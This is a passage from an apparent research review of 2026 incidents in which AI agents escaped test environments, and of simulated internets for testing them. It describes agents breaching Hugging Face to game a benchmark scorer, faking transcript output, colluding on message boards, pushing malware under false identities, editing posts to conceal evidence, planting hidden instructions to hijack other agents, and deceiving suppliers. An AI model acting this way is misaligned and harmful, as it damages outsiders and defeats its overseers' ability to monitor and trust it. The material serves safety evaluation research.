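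| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage, and OpenAI starts a security investigation the next day |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which wipes the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves the restart of experiments |
| 8 July | Agents set up two new message boards within hours of each other |
| 9 July | Agents take over an outside sandbox, which gives them easier access to the internet |
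| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, then run their own code there |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began.

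The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to cheat on the benchmark without being caught. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and soon worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. They hoped that other agents' records on Hugging Face would show how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

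The agents obtained private database records and private code from Hugging Face. The sandbox they used as a staging post belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI was also a victim, because by 19 July its agents had administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory.

The outage on 4 July had given OpenAI an early warning. The company fixed the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator access, and wiped the messages. But agents could still create directories, and they were communicating again within a day of the restart. One agent founded the main board independently, a few hours after others had started one, so the discovery of the channel was not a fluke under these conditions. Agents may also have partly learned the behaviour in training, since OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that they had been using unsanctioned message boards there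 since May.

METR estimates that its roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of these agents' activity on the board. At least 96 of the transcripts contain output that the agents faked by running one command while the transcript showed another. All the fakes that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more careful fake would be harder to find. A testbed's protected logs therefore need to record what the machine did, independently of the commands the agent appeared to give.

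METR's investigation did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents had attacked other organisations. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators report that they noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

### The UK AI Security Institute

According to its *Incident Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

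Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, which makes the gap between the two rates less meaningful than it looks. Agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

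In that effort, an agent apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a code change containing malware, then invented people to vouch for the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. A maintainer refused to approve the change. When people objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents it assessed, one of which also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess AISI's transcripts separately.

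The damage seems to have been small. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. No system was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days.

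Accounts differ on what the agents were told. AISI says it did not specifically instruct them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit their internet use, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports the same from AISI's technical report. But in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI describes its model's two actions as uses of the internet that the test prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be true if the prompt prohibited only some uses of the internet, but confirming that would require the full prompts.

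The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough, but it still describes the extent and severity of the behaviour as unexpected. The conditions Willison cites explain why the agents could attack real targets, but they explain less about why only a minority did.

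It is also unclear whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

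### Open paths, failed isolation and permitted access

In Anthropic's tests, the barrier between the agents and the internet was missing, and neither company had noticed. Trying to reach an outside website from each machine before the first run would have exposed the fault. OpenAI might have learned little from the same check, because its barriers existed and the agents got around them through a service they needed for ordinary work. At AISI, a connection test would have shown the system working as designed, because the institute had chosen to allow the traffic. It had failed to foresee how agents would use it.

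These faults also affect what each incident can show about a model. A false statement in their prompts gave Anthropic's agents some reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic's original explanation does not apply as easily to AISI's agents, which had open internet access by design. Mythos 5 acted destructively in both settings, so the false statement probably wasn't the whole cause of its behaviour in Anthropic's test. But AISI's agents were also working on an artificial network, and could have believed that the project and its maintainers were part of it.

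Nearly all the incidents involved broken tasks. Opus 4.7 could not reach its target, the research model's target switched itself off, and Opus 4.6 could not quit. Many OpenAI agents had tasks with no solution. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Xie and colleagues guarded against such faults in ClashBench by confirming that each task could succeed on its own before measuring how agents behaved.

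The pattern suggests that broken tasks raise the risk, but investigators started from runs that had gone wrong. None of the companies reports how many agents met a broken task and stopped, and without that figure it is impossible to say how much the risk rises. AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so making every task solvable would not have prevented it entirely.

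### How the test agents treated one another

Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved a single agent, and the company found no attempt to contact other agents. In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, agents from separate runs communicated and mostly helped one another. Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, because the agents cooperated against their testers' wishes and at the expense of outsiders.

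The agents on OpenAI's message board organised themselves quickly. One with a large remaining budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work. They developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared files. On one team, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. A teammate hesitated to replace the file without permission, so it announced a countdown and uploaded a copy only when nobody objected. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate. The agents in ClashBench rarely showed such care towards a program that was using a resource they wanted.

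Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their runs. They argued, for example, that an agent had already lost its chance to pass and could save hundreds of others. Several agents crashed or broke their own runs as a result. This is a borderline case of destructive agent-to-agent behaviour, because the agents damaged their own runs but did so at another agent's request. One agent, however, was less willing to take the risk itself. It proposed leaving behind small programs that would report on the scorer after the agents that wrote them had finished, but it deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

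Cooperation was easy in this setting because the agents had little to compete for. Any agent that learned a trick for fooling the scorer could use it without preventing others from passing. In Anthropic's migration experiment, by contrast, only one programming language could win. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The lack of sabotage is therefore weak evidence that large groups of agents would remain peaceful if their tasks conflicted.

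The agents did come into conflict over shared resources. One agent found that another had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and set out to reverse the change. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. After cases of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. In the 4 July outage, as in the case of the flooded job queue in Anthropic's research, agents disrupted a shared service without attacking its users.

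The report may make the agents look more cooperative than they were. The investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view, and they suspect that its summaries exaggerated the cooperation.

At AISI, agents used GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. One agent left messages there offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS, adds that an agent asked the others to respect a shared limit on their use of an online service.

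This channel connected successive runs as well as simultaneous ones, since an agent could read what another had written in an earlier run. Resetting every machine between runs would not have removed it. Such leftovers put outsiders at risk, and in experiments on conflict they also threaten the validity of the results, because an agent that appears to form a truce on its own may be following advice from a previous run.

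In the same effort at AISI, Mythos 5 also tried to hijack other people's agents by planting hidden instructions where it expected AI coding assistants to find and obey them. It left the next AI agent a false notice that its malicious change had already been approved, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. Mythos 5 offered help to agents working on its own challenge, however, so a testbed in which every agent has the same task would be unlikely to bring out such hijacking attempts.

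## Simulated internets

A simulated internet provides imitations of real online services. If Mythos 5 had been using an imitation of PyPI, its malicious package would have reached nobody. Researchers can build these imitations by writing programs that give fixed replies, running working copies of the real services, or using a language model to generate each reply. An agent's request to a registry for a software package, here called P, shows how well each method works.

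### Programs that give fixed replies

INetSim, a free program for malware analysts, is an early example of a simulated internet. Some malware does little until it can reach the internet, so INetSim imitates common services on a closed network, including websites, email and DNS, which turns website names into addresses. It gives prepared responses regardless of what the malware requests.

If an agent on such a network tries to install P, its machine looks up the registry's address, and the stand-in returns its own. The machine then requests the package, and the stand-in sends a prepared file of roughly the right type. That may be enough for malware that only checks whether a download works, but an installer opens the file, finds no package inside and reports an error. The connection may fail before the download, because the stand-in can't prove that it is the real registry unless researchers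 set up the agent's machine to trust it.

An agent can also notice that the stand-in accepts requests the real internet would reject. Unregistered website names still lead somewhere, and a misspelt package name returns the same file as the correct one. The stand-in also doesn't save changes, so it may confirm that the agent has uploaded a new version of P, then send the old prepared file when the agent downloads it. Replies also tend to arrive faster than they would from a distant server.

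Researchers can fix each of these faults with more code, but they have to predict what agents will ask for. Fixed replies have the advantage that the same request gets the same answer in every run, so the stand-in can't be the reason two runs turned out differently.

### Working copies of websites and registries

A replica runs real or closely imitated software on a closed network and is stocked with copied or invented content. On a replica of a package registry, an agent that requests package P receives the actual package, which installs and runs. If one agent uploads a new version, another can download it. Researchers could therefore use a replica to study how agents affect one another through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory.

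The main weakness of simulated internets is missing content. Suppose an agent tries to install a software package that needs 12 others, and the replica has an independent 95% chance of holding each one. The chance that it holds all 12 is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so nearly half of such installations would fail. Researchers can copy each package together with everything it needs, but they still have to guess which packages agents will try to install.

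A replica also gets no updates from the real site after researchers copy it, so an agent may notice that nobody has released anything for months. Separate replicas can contradict each other, for example if the registry offers version 2.1 of P but the copied code-sharing site ends at version 2.0. Because a replica keeps the changes agents make, researchers have to reset it between runs. Otherwise, agents could leave messages for later runs, as AISI's agents did on GitHub.

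### Replies written by a language model

ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to simulate an agent's tools. Researchers describe what a tool accepts and returns, and the model writes the tool's output. When an agent tries to install a software package, the model takes the command, the scenario and the earlier exchanges as input and writes a plausible record of a successful installation, although nothing has been installed.

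Containment is simple in this design. If the simulator generates every reply, the agent's commands never run, and a successful attack changes only the description of a system. Researchers can also vary the environment easily, turning a registry into a hospital database by rewriting a paragraph.

However, the simulator has to stay consistent with everything it has made up. If the agent lists the files in P and opens one much later, the contents should match the name, size and version in the list. A computer calculates a file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, but a language model will often have to invent one. Two checks of the same file might then give different codes, which would look like tampering to a careful agent. Time is also simulated, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a program to finish may get the result at once, along with a record showing that ten minutes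 have passed.

With two agents, the simulator also has to track what each has done. If agent A uploads a new version of P, agent B should be able to download it, but it can't if each agent has its own simulator and the simulators share no record. A single simulator avoids this problem but may resolve conflicts unrealistically. When both agents try to take the same lock, a real operating system gives it to one of them by a fixed rule, whereas a language model may produce whichever outcome makes the better story. An experiment on conflict would then partly measure the simulator's behavior. Ordinary code should probably control locks, accounts and files, with the language model writing only web pages and messages.

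Petri is a current open-source tool of this kind. Researchers give an auditor model a scenario, and the auditor simulates the user and the tools over many turns. Another model then grades the transcript. The auditor can adapt to the tested model, for instance by adding pressure when that model hesitates. Petri is the public version of a system that Anthropic uses to test its own models, although the internal version lets the auditor do more.

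### Anthropic's three replications

In September 2026, Anthropic used the internal system to recreate parts of the summer's incidents and test eight production models on them.

The first replication ran capture-the-flag tasks on a simulated internet, and models could solve them only by going outside the stated scope. The original prompts had set no scope, so the replication gave models a clearer limit to break. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

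In the second, models had ordinary tasks in software engineering, data engineering or running software systems that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross the sandbox's boundary.

The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The prompt told the model that it was in a cyber evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. The task had no honest solution, and the model could reach the flag only through a simulated package manager and a simulated Hugging Face. The model could also find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. Anthropic made each step easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

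| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag tasks | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to exploit flawed rewards | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

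Anthropic reports the capture-the-flag rates out of 150 runs. If that means 150 for each model, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are effectively tied. Mythos 5's rate is higher than both by far more than sampling error could plausibly explain.

The models rank differently on the two sets of tasks. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of its capture-the-flag runs. Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than Opus 4.8 on the capture-the-flag tasks but the highest rate of sandbox escape attempts. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst production model across all the replications and, in the caption to its sandbox chart, as the most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6's rate in that chart is eleven points higher. A model's rate on one set of tasks evidently doesn't predict well which other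 limits it will respect.

The zeros for Hugging Face don't rule out a low but dangerous attack rate. The variant's error bar runs from roughly 26% to 52%, about what 50 runs would give. A model with a 2% chance of attacking in each run would show no attacks in 50 runs about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Among 30,000 agents, the same rate would produce about 600 attackers, not far below the roughly 700 in the real incident. Anthropic tried several versions of the scenario, so its production models may have had more than 50 runs each, but ruling out a rate that matters at OpenAI's scale would take many more.

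The notes on the simulated message board also never changed in response to the tested model, whereas OpenAI's agents could ask questions, divide up work and press one another to take risks. The replication shows whether a model will follow instructions left by other agents, which is only part of what happened on the real board.

### A model trained to exploit flawed rewards

The variant in the last row comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model in 80 environments where models could earn a high score by cheating. These were real training environments that models had exploited or that Anthropic's reviewers had found exploitable.

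In simulations where another language model wrote every tool's reply, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and third-party systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

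The comparison with the original model is stronger evidence than a single rate, because both versions faced the same kind of simulator and its flaws alone can't explain why they behaved so differently. The training might still have made the model more likely to exploit those flaws, for instance by teaching it to look for signs of a badly built task. The experiment supports the claim that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to carry out long attacks, but it doesn't show how often such a model would attack real systems.

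Anthropic suspects that the same kind of training also explains most of the differences between models in the sandbox replication, but it has not confirmed this, and the production models differ in many other ways.

### How the auditor affects the rates

Anthropic warns that its capture-the-flag rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. For example, if a model takes a harmful opportunity 10% of the time, 10% of runs would be harmful in a fixed environment with one opportunity. If an auditor gives the same model five separate opportunities, about 41% of runs (1 − 0.9^5) would include at least one harmful act. The auditor could raise the rate further by using persuasion to make each opportunity more tempting.

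Anthropic also does not know how often the conditions in its scenarios, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, occur in real use. ClashBench, by Xie and colleagues, has the same problem because every run contains a conflict. But ClashBench gives every model the same conflicts, whereas Anthropic's adaptive auditor may push some models harder than others, so Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking of its models.

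The auditor also writes the messages that supposedly come from people, and these can read as if a language model wrote them. Some models correctly concluded that the environment was fake, and Anthropic can't rule out that this belief made them more willing to cause harm.

Researchers could estimate the auditor's effect by running each scenario twice, once with an auditor that tries to provoke harm and once with an auditor that only answers as the real service or person might. If a model caused harm in 80% of runs with the first auditor and 20% with the second, most of the 80% would depend on provocation. The test would not detect faults that both auditors share, such as unconvincing messages.

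An auditor that looks for harm can still find failures that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios that brought out biased reasoning, such as arguing that publishing a malicious package does not count as an attack. It ran each scenario five times on each of 11 models, for 660 runs in total. A grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic chose the scenarios because they produced bad reasoning, so these averages describe performance under stress. Building 12 separate networks for these tests would have been slow and expensive.

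### Ideas that spread through a simulated population

A simulated internet can also contain a population of agents that influence one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how ideas spread in three settings, ranging from a small team in constant contact to a replica of a social network. The agents were real language models that could run commands in sandboxes, but their community and the history of their contacts were artificial.

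The first setting was the coding team of six agents. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had a language model write candidates, tested them on other agents, and repeatedly revised the most successful ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to an ideology of AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were not. When the first infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the ideology on, few of the others adopted it.

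Some infected agents turned against teammates that had not joined them. One called another agent a "Hostile Artifact" and urged an ally to help lock down the codebase. In a run with a nationalist ideology, an agent proposed isolating a teammate that had not replied and ignoring or overwriting its messages. Talk of converting or purging others was fairly common in Gemini 3 Flash teams with harmful ideologies, but the measure covers only what agents said to one another, not how often they carried out the threats. The probing of the cloud platform that hosted the sandbox happened in only one of 20 trials.

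The second setting tested whether an idea could survive a long chain of brief meetings. An infected agent met a new one, and each had ten turns to act. The researchers then erased the new agent's conversation but kept its files. If those files contained the idea and instructions for passing it on, the agent went on to meet others. The researchers fixed the number of meetings at each step because infected agents could otherwise have multiplied too fast to simulate.

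The idea tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that it passes the idea on in a meeting. This probability depended heavily on where the agent stored the idea. Every agent could edit a file that the harness added to its instructions at the start of each session. Infected agents that stored the idea in this file passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for those that stored it in another file. At these rates, each agent in the first group would need to meet about two others for the idea to spread, and each agent in the second about six. Agents in the second group often did not mention the idea at all in their next session.

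These rates are for instructions to perform an action, which ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Ideologies were harder to preserve because agents rephrased them. After several meetings, a message about American dominance had become one about the computer system the agents ran on.

Resistance varied by model, but more capable models were not always more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 removed the instructions from its own file and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do were less likely to spread the instructions, mostly because they got distracted. A short written warning protected Haiku 4.5 even when the researchers tried to get past it over 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts. Some agents with the warning persuaded infected agents to remove the instructions.

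The third setting was Clawstagram, a local replica of Moltbook, the social network for agents. Six agents first filled it with posts and comments. In each round, a new agent browsed the site, where the latest post contained the instructions. If the agent adopted them, the researchers erased its conversation, moved the site forward by two hours and let the agent post again. They then tested the next agent with that post.

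Some posts infected the first agent, but none of the messages infected a second agent through the first agent's own post, even though the researchers made exposure easy by placing the post at the top of the site. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only when they combined persuasion with conventional malware.

The replica's content may have contributed to the failure. The six agents that filled the site wrote a lot about consciousness and digital souls, and infected agents picked up these themes. In one case, a request to create a file and welcome newcomers became a meditation on the nature of arrival. On a site full of recipes or programming advice, agents might have copied the request more faithfully. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with different posts on the replica.

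Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared the replica with the real site. They searched a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, half of which belonged to one spam campaign, and found about 2,000 apparent attempts to spread something from agent to agent. Most of the activity came from a few accounts. In the most prominent case, seven synchronised bots posted most of the messages, and once the bots stopped, other agents soon stopped reposting them. One campaign, for an invented religion, lasted slightly longer, though people may have helped it. This evidence from the real site gives some support to the negative result on Clawstagram. Simulations of this kind rarely have such support.

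The chain of meetings has no such support, and it probably makes spreading easier than in ordinary use, because its agents mostly started with nothing to do and a partner already connected. It may also understate the risk, because the researchers developed their messages mainly against two models, and other methods might produce messages that work on more resistant ones. Anderson reads the results as showing that the risk is easy to reduce for now, but suggests that they may also show how hard it is to simulate the kind of ideas that would arise and spread in real groups of agents.

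### Competing businesses

Vending-Bench Arena, made by the testing company Andon Labs, simulates a market instead of a computer network. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and tries to make as much money as it can. It grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a game for one agent in which models managed stock, orders, prices and daily fees over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In a contest this long, an agent may therefore break an agreement with a rival because it has forgotten the agreement.

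The current single-agent version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers one simulated year and scores each model on its final bank balance. Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists hostile suppliers among the difficulties this version added.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model played alone six times, starting with $500, and then all three competed in four games.

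| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. All three models earned less when they had competitors, but sharing customers would lower earnings even if every model behaved well, so the lower balances are not evidence of sabotage. To look for sabotage, researchers would need to compare these games with others in which the rivals followed simple, honest pricing rules. Four games are also too few to rank Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, which finished within $200 of each other.

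The three models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms suppliers had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. If the final balance is the only score, an agent loses nothing by cheating a supplier unless the simulation makes the supplier respond. The Cyber Grand Challenge likewise encouraged attacks by not penalising them.

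Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a different outcome in an earlier contest. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices once they learned that they would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, but soon sold below it.

The two contests involved different models, so they don't show that AI agents in general have become less inclined to collude. Training can clearly affect this, as it did with Claude's earlier cartels. A model may also act against its stated opinion. Claude Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, but Anthropic found that it later made excuses for fixing prices in a business evaluation.

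## How much realism is needed to bring out real failures

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs on AISI's cyber range, which was connected to the real internet, and severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation. The tasks differed, and Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke harm, so realism may not explain the gap. But models may behave worse in a setting they think is fake, and if so, a test can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one.

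Realism has several parts, and a testbed can have some without the others. One is technical detail, such as clocks, certificates and error messages. Another is whether the people and companies in a scenario have plausible names and write as humans do. A third is the stakes, meaning what somebody would lose if the scenario were real. Realism also depends on whether the task has an honest solution, whether a run lasts ten actions or a thousand, and whether the agent works alone, beside copies of itself or among unfamiliar agents. Researchers have varied some of these features and measured the effect, but for others the evidence is indirect or missing.

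### Replaying the moments before an attack

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which resampled three of its incidents, sometimes after editing what the model had just read. Since everything else up to that point was identical, a consistent difference between edited and unedited replays is probably due to the edit. In replays that lasted several turns, a Claude model simulated the responses of the systems the agent was using. A language model then graded whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

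Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each output from the original run in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the copies had to say whether each output was real, while the original agent commented only when it chose to. But silence explains only part of the gap, since the agent ignored the question 27% of the time and described what it saw as part of the simulation 72% of the time.

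Anthropic then replayed the run from action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added details, such as certificate information, that made the surroundings look more real or more fake. At action 67, real-looking details raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The added details had no clear effect on how often the model acted outside the sandbox. It did so in about 45% of replays from action 67 and in 74% to 89% of replays from action 58, whichever details it saw.

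A plain statement worked better. When Anthropic added one line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model was therefore willing to avoid a real target, but only when the evidence that it was real was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic tested the model with evidence about permission as well as evidence of realism.

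| What Anthropic added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, so the difference between 69% and 67% is a single replay. In most of the replays where the model acted, it only read pages or user data. More aggressive actions, such as changing data or trying to bypass a login, fell from 21% of replays to 2% when the system displayed the notice.

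The registration record could make little difference because Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real. When asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it had permission to be there. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always conceded that it had none. To test whether a model like this respects other people's property, researchers need clear signs that the property belongs to someone else more than they need convincing certificates.

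Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other details look fake, it never backed off. They also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off in every replay if this opening said the target was real, and in none if it said the internet was simulated. This shows that a firm belief that the target was real would have stopped the attack, but not how often the model would have reached that belief by itself. Even a neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, so writing part of the model's reasoning may itself affect the result.

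The 5.5% figure is hard to extrapolate to a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions (1 − 0.945^12 ≈ 0.49). If the model kept making the same decision for the same reasons, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which scenario is closer to the truth.

The replays have other limits. They began after the model had taken dozens or hundreds of actions on its course, and it may have continued partly because the record showed it already doing so. Inserted text and simulated replies can also look out of place. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. All three records also come from cyber exercises in which the agent was told to attack, so they don't show how an agent installing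 software would respond to the same cues.

### Plausible people and working clocks

Researchers who build a simulation can remove its obvious flaws before the first run. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support in a simulated four-person lunar habitat. Over many shifts, messages attached to the habitat's telemetry argued that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's job. In early trials, agents noticed that the crew had placeholder names, that the equipment had never run, and that two consecutive readings had the same timestamp. Habdank then gave the crew the names of living astronauts, ran the habitat for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over, and made the clock advance with each tool call.

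After Habdank's corrections, the agents rarely mentioned a simulation in their shift reports, but some models still did so in the reasoning recorded alongside them. In 672 episodes, only three reports contained the word "simulation" or a close relative, all of them after the attack had begun. In its reasoning, however, Grok 4.7 called its setting a simulation before any attack arrived in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), usually during the first shift. The older Grok 4.6 did so in 6 of 84 episodes (7%) with the same instructions. Some of the suspicion may have come from the job itself, since a language model is unlikely to be running a moon base, however realistic its clock.

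Calling the setting a simulation did not make Grok 4.7 safer. In six episodes, its instructions described the channel that carried the attack as its official assignment. It cut life support in all six, after calling the setting a simulation in five. In six others, the same text arrived as a message from a peer. It never cut life support in these, though it called the setting a simulation in five. The numbers are small, but as with Opus 4.7, the agent's behavior depended more on who it thought had authority than on whether it thought the setting was real.

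Habdank made the corrections before the main experiment, so there is no comparison between crews with placeholder names and crews with realistic ones. The research model's replays provide some evidence that names matter, because it never backed off from a fictitious company. But a drop from 5.5% to zero is small, and Anthropic also changed other details in some of the replays.

How convincing the people in a scenario are may matter more than their names. Anthropic examined the capture-the-flag simulations in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful. In 76% of them, the model treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports similar reasoning in a recreation of AISI's incident, where Mythos 5 often concluded,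 for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. Unconvincing characters can therefore give a model an excuse for harmful actions even on a convincing network, although the incident shows that a model can make the same excuse when the people are real.

### Higher stakes

Habdank tested whether agents are more careful when lives appear to depend on them by comparing the lethal attack with a harmless one, which used the same style of argument to persuade agents to skip a redundant telemetry check. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. GPT-5.6 agents that received the attack as an official assignment left life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17.

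That difference is only suggestive, because Habdank made about 100 such comparisons. The two requests also differed in how easily an agent could verify them. It could compare the claim that the check had expired with its own instructions, but it could not verify that another station had taken over responsibility for the crew. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that raising the stated stakes makes agents behave as they would with real lives at risk. High stakes can also make a test easier to recognize, because few people currently let a language model make such decisions.

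### Tasks without a solution and runs that last

The task itself has clearer effects. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, split the attack on Hugging Face into four kinds of misbehaviour and built a small, simple environment for each. The tasks had no honest solution. In one, agents had to fill in missing blood-test results from files they could not reach. In all 64 runs of that task, the model GLM 5.2 tried to use an internal package service to get outside access. It expressed reservations about this in two runs and went ahead in both, but in 47 runs it worried that inventing the results would be wrong.

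Slocum and colleagues reproduced all four kinds of misbehaviour, so bringing them out did not require a detailed copy of OpenAI's systems. They warn that the simplicity of the setup may have raised the rates of misbehaviour, because agents with few things to try will concentrate on those. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Since the tasks were impossible by design, the rates do not measure how often the agents would have misbehaved on solvable ones.

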